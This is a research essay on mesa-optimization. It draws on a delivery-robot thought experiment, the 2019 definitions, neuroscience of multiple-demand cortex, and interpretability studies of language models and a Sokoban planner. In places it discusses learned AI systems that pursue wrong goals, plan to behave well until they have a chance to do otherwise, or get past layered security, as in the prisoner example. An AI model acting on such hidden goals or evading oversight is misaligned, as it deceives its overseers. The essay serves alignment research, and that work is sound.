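The controller could take at least three forms. A lookup table would store the rule that heavy parcels go by lift. A gate would assign each module a learned value (3, 7 and 4 for a heavy parcel) and activate the module with the highest. A predictor would use a model of the building to estimate each option's chance of arrival and time, score the options from those estimates and pick the best. It could also score combinations, such as taking the ramp to the first floor and then the stairs.

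All three controllers choose the lift. If the robot then receives a notice that the lift is closed, which never happened in training, the table still outputs "lift" and the gate still gives the lift a value of 7. The predictor lowers the lift's chance of arrival to 0, which changes the lift's score to −2, and sends the robot up the ramp. An announced change in rewards would test the brain's choice of control signals in the same way.

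The test might not distinguish the gate from the predictor if closure notices had been common in training, because the gate could have learned to give the lift a low value whenever it received one. Only inspecting the mechanism could then tell them apart.

| Controller | Searches internally? | Represents an objective? | Mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | No | No | No |
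| Gate | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes, if training produced the search |

All three are controllers in Demski's sense, because they act on a single world and can't take back a failed delivery. The predictor also performs selection inside its model. Any of the three could pursue the wrong goal if, for example, every destination in training had a red door.

Whether the gate counts as a mesa-optimizer is disputed because it fits the wording of the definition. It scores each option in a set and picks the highest, which looks like a very small search. The scores also estimate what the programmers reward, so one could call the function that produces them an objective.

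Barnett rejects this reading in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*. His example is a simple network that moves towards the nearest key in a game, or along a wall if no key is in sight. The network makes a selection only at the last step, when it picks the output with the highest value, and the learned rule has already determined those values by then.

The 2019 paper's examples support Barnett's view. Like the gate, an image classifier scores each option and outputs the highest, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers don't generally optimize. They also suggest that a deep Q-network, which learns a value for each action and usually takes the highest, might learn to plan as TreeQN does. That suggestion would be odd if taking the highest value already counted as optimizing. So the gate is probably not a mesa-optimizer in the sense they intended, even though their wording could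 include it.

A gate may still depend on search that took place earlier. If the robot ran its predictor overnight and stored the results as values, the gate could use them the next day without predicting anything. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a similar case to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move and relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of explicit search. According to the essay, current networks probably work more like this than like a clean search algorithm, with many rules of thumb that contain or imitate pieces of search. On that view, mesa-optimization is a matter of degree.

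### Search by the whole system

So far each controller has chosen between modules that move the robot. The lookup table can also be part of a system that searches, if its modules include a route simulator, a scorer and a memory that keeps whichever route has the higher score:

| Cue | What the table activates |
|---|---|
| New parcel | Simulator, with the first route |
| Prediction ready | Scorer |
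| Score ready | Memory, which keeps the better route |
| Memory updated, routes left to try | Simulator, with the next route |
| Memory updated, no routes left | The modules needed for the stored route |

For the heavy parcel, the memory first holds the stairs with a score of 3, replaces them with the lift at 7, and keeps the lift when the ramp scores 4. The table only responds to cues, never compares two routes and contains no objective. The simulator predicts one route at a time, and the scorer rates it without information about the alternatives. Yet the whole system searches, because it produces candidates, evaluates them against the objective in the scorer and keeps the best.

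A commenter on Barnett's lander essay argued that subroutines may together amount to a search when the system calls them in a certain order. The commenter later withdrew this as an objection to Barnett's argument, having misread it as a claim about agents with no search at all, but the point about order still holds. Another commenter gives the example of an ant colony, whose combined behaviour amounts to a search whether or not any single ant searches. When the pattern breaks down, the ants can follow one another in a circle, called a death spiral.

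Hubinger and colleagues also apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to the whole network that implements an optimization process, and they warn that it does not mean a separate agent inside the network. If training produced the robot's table and modules together, the complete system would therefore be a mesa-optimizer, even though the table alone is not.

It is less clear whether a network is a mesa-optimizer when people supply some parts of the search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that future networks may combine their own rules of thumb with external tools such as a physics engine, and that a language model can reason further by writing out its steps than it can in one pass. If programmers provide the simulator and the scorer, and the network learns to call them in a useful order, then training has assembled the search from parts that people built. The 2019 definition does not specify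 how much of a search must be learned. Jensen's planning model raises the same difficulty, because its designers built in the option of imagining a route.

The question about the brain has the same structure. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a base optimizer that selected for the spread of genes but produced brains with other objectives, as when people decide not to have children. They offer this only as an analogy, but if we accept it, the mesa-optimizer is the brain, and the multiple-demand (MD) network is one of its parts. Evidence that the MD network only controls and routes would rule out one location for the search, but it wouldn't show that the brain does no searching. A person who compares three ways to get somewhere before leaving home has searched, whichever brain regions were responsible.

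Where the objective is located still matters for changing a system's goal. In the robot, replacing the scorer would change which route it selects, whereas changing the table might stop the search or make it skip a route. Neither change would be as simple if the objective were spread across all the parts.

### A narrow or a broad definition

Researchers can check whether a network meets the narrow definition by looking inside it. If the network searches, they can look for the options it compares and the objective it uses, then test whether that objective matches the intended one. Hubinger hopes that this structure would let researchers take models apart into understandable pieces. The narrow definition also excludes trivial cases, such as a bottle cap. A purely behavioural definition could include them, because any object's behaviour maximizes some objective, if only that of behaving exactly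 as it does.

The narrow definition is less precise than it sounds. The gate shows that "search" and "objective" need clearer definitions, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes that a literal reading might count even sparse linear regression, a standard statistical method. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem in a footnote. They are ultimately worried about a system that coherently pursues an unsafe objective, and they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

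Barnett thinks the narrow definition excludes even people, the standard example of mesa-optimizers. He thinks people usually consider at most three or four options when making a decision, and probably don't compare them against an explicit objective. If people can be dangerous anyway, a system doesn't have to be a mesa-optimizer to be dangerous. Other commenters objected that people sometimes plan explicitly, for example to get out of debt.

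One of them imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Bob works on it for one hour a day, and Carol would leave only if she found a door open. The prison has five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable. If Carol's chances at each layer are independent, the probability that all five fail her at once is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This calculation doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, who can plan for all five to fail at once. Most of Bob's day resembles Carol's, but his one hour of planning makes him nearly as great a risk as Alice. The risk from a system therefore depends on whether search explains any substantial part of its behaviour, even if it doesn't explain all of it.

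This example supports the narrow definition's focus on search, as long as the definition includes systems that search only occasionally. It also shows that a purely behavioural description can miss the difference between Bob and Carol, who may behave alike for months. But it doesn't resolve the case of the lander, which reaches the wrong place without planning. Demski similarly suggests that a controller without search could cause severe harm, though not by planning to behave well until it has a chance to do otherwise.

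A broader definition would cover any learned system that competently pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. A co-author of the 2019 paper, commenting on Barnett's essay, was happy to drop the claim that such systems are optimizers and keep only the claim that their goals can differ from the reward. This definition fits the risk better, but it gives researchers less guidance on what to look for inside a network. Someone inspecting the robot's lookup table for a stored objective would find none and could wrongly conclude that the robot was safe. They would have to check which cues the table responds to and whether those cues still mean the same thing outside training.

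## What each reading implies for networks trained on many tasks

The definition of a mesa-optimizer does not specify how often training will produce one. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on varied tasks makes a mesa-optimizer more likely, citing human evolution as an example. The dispute about the multiple-demand (MD) network affects how well this example supports their argument, because the dispute is about whether the human brain has a general search process in one place.

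### The argument from varied tasks

Most policies (ways of choosing actions) do badly at any given task, so something has to select a good one. Hubinger and colleagues measure this selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The training algorithm can do the selecting by building in good habits, or the trained network can do it while running by searching for a good action. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so a network does not need to search. Chess has far too many positions for a few simple rules to give perfect play, and the best programs in 2019 relied on a search that programmers had built in.

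Suppose a network has to learn N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer can do P bits of work in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits every time it runs, and divides the rest among the tasks:

bits per task = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

With invented numbers, let P be 1,000 and let a search that contributes 8 bits cost 400 to build:

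| Number of tasks | Bits per task without search | Bits per task with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 68 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8.6 |

Here the search is worth building if there are more than 50 tasks. Building it takes the same effort however many tasks there are, while each task gets less of the benefit of tuning as the number of tasks grows. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

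They also argue that search saves storage. A list of every turn in a long maze is long, but a procedure for finding a path through any maze can be short. If training favours networks with short descriptions, it might produce the general procedure even from a single maze. Limited capacity also pushes a network to compress what it learns.

Put together, the case for a general optimizer has five premises:

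1. The tasks differ so much that a solution to one is of little use in the others.
2. The network can't store a good separate solution for every task.
3. A search procedure takes less training or storage than those separate solutions.
4. The network can afford to run the search whenever it acts.
5. Training can reach the search through small improvements.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss reasons to doubt the last two. If training penalizes slow networks, it will tend to produce networks that have useful rules built in rather than ones that search as they run. A search algorithm may also be hard to learn by gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, because the algorithm may be useless until a large part of it is in place.

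The second premise has some experimental support. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a varying number of random sources. The networks memorised the sources when there were few, but kept to a general method when there were many, apparently because they couldn't encode them all. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, report a similar shift as tasks became more varied. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such shifts as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

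But the general method that Gibson and colleagues found was to look for earlier occurrences of the current item and see what followed them. This method doesn't compare options against a goal, so varied tasks and limited capacity may favour a compact general method without favouring search.

The first premise is doubtful for a different reason: tasks often share parts. The experiments with 64 tasks used only twelve rules. If all 64 tasks needed separate policies, search would come out slightly ahead on the numbers above, with 17.4 bits per task to 15.6. If training can tune the twelve rules instead, N falls to 12, and tuning without search comes out ahead, with 83 bits to 58. This leaves out the controller needed to combine the rules, but the result clearly depends on what counts as a separate task. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague because an environment can be divided at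 several levels.

### What to expect inside a trained network

Each reading of the MD network suggests a different way that a single trained network might solve mazes, block puzzles and word puzzles such as turning CAT into DOG.

If MD cortex searches for solutions itself, the brain is an example of varied demands producing one shared optimizer. The artificial network might also have one part that produces and scores candidates in all three puzzles, including candidates it later rejects. Removing that part should hurt performance most on problems with many candidates and least on problems where the network has learned the answer. The network should also be able to solve a fourth puzzle without further training when given the rules, if it can predict what each move does.

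If MD cortex controls and routes, the shared part of a trained network would set up the task, and specialist parts would solve the puzzles. Without the shared part, the network might make competent moves for the wrong puzzle, and a cue before each step should restore much of its performance. The intact network should do well on a new puzzle that combines familiar operations, but badly on one that requires an operation no specialist has learned.

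This second possibility also affects a safety proposal by Hubinger and colleagues that developers might avoid mesa-optimizers by training many narrow systems instead of one general system. A simple controller could still assemble a search from a narrow simulator and a narrow scorer, as the lookup table did in the delivery robot. To prevent this, developers would also have to restrict how the systems work together.

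The third possibility follows Mione and colleagues' proposal that MD regions hold a model of the task. One part of the network might represent the pieces of a problem in their roles, while other parts predict the results of moves and evaluate them. The search would be spread across all these parts. Damage to the task model should produce errors that put the right pieces in the wrong roles, such as changing O to A instead of A to O.

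| | MD cortex searches | MD cortex controls and routes | MD cortex builds task models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part | Produces and scores candidates | Represents the task and selects specialists | Binds the pieces of a problem into roles |
| Effect of removing it | Worse with more candidates | Wrong operation or wrong order | Right pieces in the wrong roles |
| New tasks | Succeeds if it can predict the results of moves | Succeeds if specialists cover every operation | Succeeds if it can represent the pieces and their relations |

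A shared part isn't, by itself, evidence for search. If the network has one part that reads the instructions, removing it will impair performance on every puzzle, even if that part does no search. The patient studies have the same limitation, because all three readings predict that MD damage lowers fluid intelligence.

Artificial networks allow better experiments. Researchers can remove a part, restore it and remove it again, while varying the number of rules and the number of candidates independently. They can also remove specialist parts one at a time. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports removal experiments across 46 tasks, but these did not vary the amount of search in this way.

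### How far the evolution analogy goes

Hubinger and colleagues contrast humans with plants. Evolution has to spread its work over a huge range of situations, so the rules it builds into plants must be simple. Humans can work out what to do in situations evolution never prepared them for, and Hubinger and colleagues regard this as, to some extent, proof that an optimizer can produce another optimizer.

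In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, one character defends comparing AI training to evolution because evolution is our only example of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. That is a good reason to study evolution, but a single case can't show how often the same thing would happen. Han and colleagues point out that biologists have stronger evidence that a trait is useful when it has evolved more than once, as wings did in bats and birds. An MD network in monkeys wouldn't count as a second case, because humans and monkeys may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Plants also live in a varied world, so variety alone isn't enough to produce search.

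It is also unclear which process in biology corresponds to training. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, separates evolution from learning within a lifetime. At two updates per second, a brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. What an animal learns is lost when it dies, except for what humans pass on through culture. AI developers don't normally train networks this way, so the essay concludes that evolution provides no evidence about such jumps.

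This distinction matters for the task-diversity argument because either process could have produced a search procedure in MD cortex. If people learn to search as they grow up, gradient descent is better compared to lifetime learning, and the relevant task diversity is the range of problems one person meets. If evolution built the search procedure, it did so by selecting DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets each connection directly. Hubinger and colleagues call DNA an information funnel and suggest that this constraint favours compact solutions such as search. The MD network lies in similar places in different people, which suggests that genes influence its layout but does not show whether they also supply a search procedure.

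#### Costs that shape brains

Brains also have to keep their wiring short. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), Clune, Mouret and Lipson simulated the evolution of networks and found that selecting for both performance and low connection costs made them more modular than selecting for performance alone. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) links modularity to similar costs in trained recurrent networks. In contrast, *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports that adding modular recurrent wiring to a model with no wiring costs didn't improve its performance.

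The brain's specialist regions might exist partly because long connections take more material and energy. If so, evidence that MD cortex controls specialists would be a weaker guide to artificial networks, which usually don't have this constraint. But these demands can't be the only reason for specialization, since Han and colleagues found separate sets of neurons for different kinds of task in language models.

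Nerve cells are also slow, so searching takes a brain a long time. At the speed of hippocampal replay, running through fifty routes in a row would take 2.5 to 5 seconds. That gives the brain a good reason to rely on habits, or on specialized regions that work in parallel. So even if MD cortex doesn't search, a faster system might still learn to search.

An artificial network can be limited by its depth as well as its speed. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row for each piece of text it produces. A language model can get around this by writing out intermediate steps. It might write one candidate answer, check it, and then write another, with little or no search inside the network at any one step.

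Hubinger and colleagues expect a system to learn search more easily if it can save intermediate results, because this gives it more time to compute. But they also expect that building a search into a system reduces the need to learn one, and a written procedure supplied by people could have the same effect. Varied training might therefore produce a system that searches in its written text without a general optimizer inside the network.

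### Conclusions that don't depend on the dispute

On every reading, planning requires information about the consequences of actions. That information might be in MD cortex, in the hippocampus or spread across several regions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an artificial agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices must contain a predictive model of its environment.

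The proof works by offering the agent two incompatible goals, either of which counts as success. For example, a repair robot might be able to fix a machine itself or fetch an engineer. If it rarely fails when success is possible, its choice reveals which option is more likely to work. A series of carefully chosen options then gives an estimate of the probability that an action leads to a particular result. The error in that estimate has an upper limit:

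error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

Here p is the true probability, n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and d is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If p is 0.8 and d is 0.1, the error is at most 0.084 when n is 51 and 0.042 when n is 201. An agent that only needs to achieve immediate results doesn't have to contain such a model.

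Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't.

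This is the firmest conclusion about networks trained on many multi-step tasks, because it doesn't depend on how the brain works, but it is weaker than the claim that such networks search. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. Training could build the model's information into a set of rules that the agent follows without planning, and a researcher could still reconstruct the model from those rules.

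A network that does many tasks also needs a way to apply the right operations to the current one. Assem and colleagues note that theorists have long expected any system capable of complex behaviour to have a flexible control structure that assembles each step. All three readings give MD cortex some part in this. But an artificial network might implement control in a dedicated part or through connections spread throughout the network, so we can't infer the mechanism from the need for control.

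The dispute does affect whether we should expect varied training to produce one reusable search process with its own objective. If multiple-demand (MD) cortex searches, humans are one example of this outcome, although the objective could still be stored elsewhere in the brain. If MD cortex only controls and routes or builds task models, the human example gives us no particular reason to look for a general optimizer in one part of a trained network. The network as a whole could still search, perhaps using different parts to evaluate different tasks.

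If removing a shared part stops a network planning, that part may still not contain the network's goal, as with the delivery robot's lookup table. To locate the goal so they can change it, researchers would have to alter what a part favours while leaving the search for plans running, and check whether the network then chooses different plans across many tasks.

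## What artificial networks trained on many tasks have learned

Researchers have found specialist parts, shared parts and search inside trained networks, but mostly not in the same network. They found the specialist and shared parts in language models, which learn many different tasks. The clearest example of learned search is in a network that plays one puzzle game.

### Specialist neurons in language models

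The broadest evidence for specialist parts comes from removal experiments by Han and colleagues. They studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Of the 46 tasks they used, 20 involved formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning, nine social reasoning and eight language, such as matching a verb to its subject.

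Each problem had an alternative version that differed in one detail and had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used these pairs to score every neuron:

attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the difference between the two versions and influences the answer. For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. Two tasks from the same domain shared an average of 12.9 per cent of the neurons selected for either task, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks from different domains.

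The researchers then selected neurons on one task and disrupted them during another. They did this by giving each neuron the activity it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

| Neurons selected on | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
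| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The same analysis of GPT-2, a much smaller model that fails the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. So shared vocabulary within each domain can't easily explain the result in the larger models.

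The size of the separation depends on the method. With the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them, so the specialists are a small group among many neurons that contribute more widely. The disruption also pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Setting one model's formal-reasoning neurons to their average activity instead reduced accuracy within the domain by 8.0 points rather than 32.9.

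Much smaller networks had already shown specialization. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and others trained a recurrent network on 20 simple tasks involving memory, decisions and categories. Groups of its units came to specialize in different operations, and the network could sometimes do a task when given a combination of the instructions for other tasks. In 2024 Laura Driscoll and others found that such networks reuse dynamical motifs, patterns of changing activity that each carry out a particular operation. For example, several tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states. When units could have only positive activity, clusters of them implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that needed its motif.

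This reuse resembles flexible hub theory's explanation of new combinations of familiar rules. It also shows that training on many tasks can produce shared parts that do not search through possible solutions, since these tasks only required the network to remember, categorize or transform a stimulus.

### Whether any set of neurons behaves like the MD network

Han and colleagues used brain research to assign the formal-reasoning tasks to the MD network, but they acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner. The assignment is especially doubtful for logic, because Kean and colleagues found no reliable rise in MD activity when deduction got harder.

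Disrupting the formal-reasoning neurons barely affected physical and social reasoning. This is another difference from the MD network, whose activity rises with many kinds of difficulty. These neurons look more like specialists in formal problems. Neurons that scored highly in two or more domains would be better candidates for an MD-like set. Han and colleagues counted these neurons but didn't disrupt them as a group, so their role is unknown.

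The scoring method could also miss a controller. A neuron that represents "this is an addition problem" would have the same activity for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so its score would be zero even if the model couldn't add without it. Some of the pairs do change an instruction, such as whether to sort numbers in ascending or descending order, but many keep the task the same. Brain scans have the same limitation when researchers subtract one condition from another. The researchers also measured the model's activity only at the last position before the answer, by which point a controller might already have acted.

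A fairer search for a controller would keep the numbers the same and change the instruction, for example from "add" to "multiply". Researchers could then look for neurons that respond to such changes in every domain, disrupt them, and see whether the model carries out the wrong operation.

### A shared workspace of unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a different kind of shared part. The researchers studied several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token through a series of layers, and every layer reads from a common list of numbers and adds its results to that list. The researchers wanted to find the part of the list that the model could put into words.

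For each layer, they measured how small changes in the list affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 passages:

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

J is a table that gives the effect of each number in this layer on each number in the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues apply J to the model's current activity, then convert the result into words as the model normally does at its last layer. This gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say, though the words needn't appear in its actual answer. They call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the part of the activity that a small number of these word patterns can describe.

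One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the answer matching the new word 70 per cent of the time across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step.

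The model seems to identify the animal first and then use the result to find the number of legs. Swapping the animal, which is the middle step, worked best at a point about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer did. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8".

The researchers also used a separate method to find the activity pattern for each middle step, then split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the pattern, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the part outside did so on 28 per cent of trials, and on 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

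#### Broadcast and selective use

If the J-space broadcasts its contents, many different operations should be able to use the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 operations, including some on animals, months and number words, swaps like this produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens captures them badly.

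Another experiment bears on whether information is broadcast or routed. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both cases, so the information was present even when the model didn't use it, as we would expect from a broadcast. Other information enters the J-space only for some tasks. When the model had to keep lines of text to a certain length, the number of characters appeared there only if the question required the model to report the number or calculate with it.

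Removing J-space activity had similarly selective effects. At each token, the researchers removed the ten strongest word patterns, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the most extensive removal, accuracy on problems with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice factual questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written text held the intermediate results.

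When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and then 49 reached the top of the lens's list in successively later layers. This pattern fits the idea that a shared part of the network makes intermediate results available to other operations, and it resembles the chain of steps in the human Turing machine proposal.

There is much less evidence of search in the J-space. The problems with a middle step require one inference after another and offer few candidates to compare. In another experiment, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the J-space. The model had already selected it, either elsewhere in the network or without comparing the two. The model can plan a little ahead, since replacing the planned rhyme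 "fight" with "light" changed an earlier word in the line as well as the rhyme. But this experiment doesn't show whether the model considered and rejected other rhymes.

The lens can't test whether the shared part binds the pieces of a problem into roles, because it produces a list of words without the relations between them. It also misses concepts that need more than one token, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the workspace only approximately.

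#### Differences from the brain theory

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has the full structure of a global workspace. They found no clearly separate processors competing to enter the workspace, and information passes forward through the layers instead of returning through recurrent connections. The specialist neurons that Han and colleagues found might act as such processors, but neither study tests whether those neurons read from the J-space or write to it.

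The evidence for ignition is also partial. When the researchers blended the inputs for two countries, activity in the early layers changed smoothly with the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network it switched sharply from one country to the other. This switch resembles the all-or-none response in the brain theory, but the researchers aren't sure the same kind of competition produces it.

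Anthropic develops the models in this study, so outside assessment is important. The company invited experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the global neuronal workspace theory (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Their response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), addresses consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the swaps and removals are evidence about how it solves problems either way.

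### A learned planner for Sokoban

The best evidence that training can produce search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and others trained a recurrent network to play it by rewarding success, without building in a search procedure or a model of what each move does. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning, though a set of complicated habits might also work better with more time.

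In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of such a network to distinguish between the two explanations. They required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them.

To find the plans, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the player's own movements. Both did far better than probes trained only on the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves. This doesn't show that the network plans, because the moves of a network that follows fixed habits are also predictable.

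The researchers then made the network wait for five moves at the start of a puzzle, and the probes' predictions became more accurate as it continued to compute. In some puzzles, the probes first showed a route through an obstacle and then a longer route around it. If the network were only following a habit that links each position directly to a move, there would be no reason to expect such revisions.

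Finally, the researchers changed the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network solved the puzzle by the long route when they did this in the network's third layer:

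| Route changed | Patterns from the probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers specified only the first direction on the long route, so the network had to find the remaining moves. This is much better evidence of planning than the probes alone, although the researchers kept the short route marked "never" throughout. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mainly from individual examples.

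#### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified much of the missing mechanism by examining the network's connections. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board, represent planned movements. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous move reduced the proportion of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. The larger number of planning channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent.

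The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It starts short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can develop.
4. Where paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the others.

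The connections that extend a path encode where each move leads, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. It also produces alternatives and rejects some of them, as MD cortex does under the problem-solving interpretation. Like the frontal model of Donnarumma and colleagues, it represents many steps of a plan at once.

In this case, gradient descent did reach a search algorithm through small improvements, which weakens one of the doubts about learned search. But the network's design probably helped. Its activity is arranged like the board, it applies the same connections to every square, and it repeats its computation several times before each move. A network without these features might not learn the same procedure as easily.

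It is less clear whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies it partly because mesa-optimizers might pursue the wrong goals. The network searches, but targets enter the search as starting points for paths, and the paths compete through the strength of their activity. It is debatable whether that amounts to an explicit objective, as it was for the delivery robot's gate. The two-route experiments don't settle this, because they changed how a box reached a target but not the goal of getting it there.

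#### One game or many

The planner generalizes well within Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in puzzles with extra boxes and with walls that appeared or disappeared during play. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 10-by-10 boards and got it to solve a 40-by-40 board by making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

But those connections describe movement on a grid, so they would not help turn CAT into DOG. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but in a separately trained network. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

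The Sokoban network learned to search from many puzzles with the same rules, so varied rules aren't necessary for search. But this result tells us little about whether training on varied tasks produces a general optimizer. To test whether varied rules lead to a shared search process, researchers could train one network on Sokoban and very different puzzles, then disrupt the activity it uses to plan in one game and see whether it performs worse in the others.

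### Fitting a predictor to examples

Some networks seem to learn a more general kind of optimization, but for a narrow purpose. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and others studied transformers that receive pairs of numbers generated by an unknown rule and then have to predict the output for a new input. The rule changes with each sequence, so the network has to work it out from the examples while its connections stay fixed.

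For a rule of the form y = wx, the network could start with w = 0 and improve it by one step of gradient descent. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual outputs, that step gives:

w = step size × sum, over the examples, of (x × y)

If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the step size is 0.2, then w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2. For a new input of 3, the prediction is 6.

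A transformer can get the same result through attention, which compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up information from them. It multiplies each example's output by the match between that example's input and the new one, adds the results and scales the sum by 0.2, which gives 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6. Von Oswald and others proved that a simplified form of attention can carry out a step of gradient descent. They found that small transformers trained on these problems made nearly the same predictions as gradient descent. Later that year they reported similar behaviour in networks that predict the next item in a sequence, and called it mesa-optimization.

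The network does optimize something in these cases, because it adjusts an internal predictor to reduce its error on the examples. But this differs from the search that MD cortex might carry out. The network chooses a value of w rather than a plan or an action, and a formula gives the improved value directly, so it can take a step without comparing candidates. Its objective is also accuracy on the examples it is given. A network could be very good at this and still have no way to determine which of several moves would bring a goal closer.

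Similar predictions are also weak evidence that two systems use the same method. For example, gradient descent and an exact formula for the best-fitting line can give nearly identical answers. Researchers can check the connections of a small network against the proposed calculation, but this is much harder in a large language model. Lingfeng Shen and others have questioned whether the result applies to large language models, which learn from ordinary text instead of sets of regression problems. Even small transformers don't always learn this way. Those that Gibson and colleagues trained on many sources relied on looking up earlier items.
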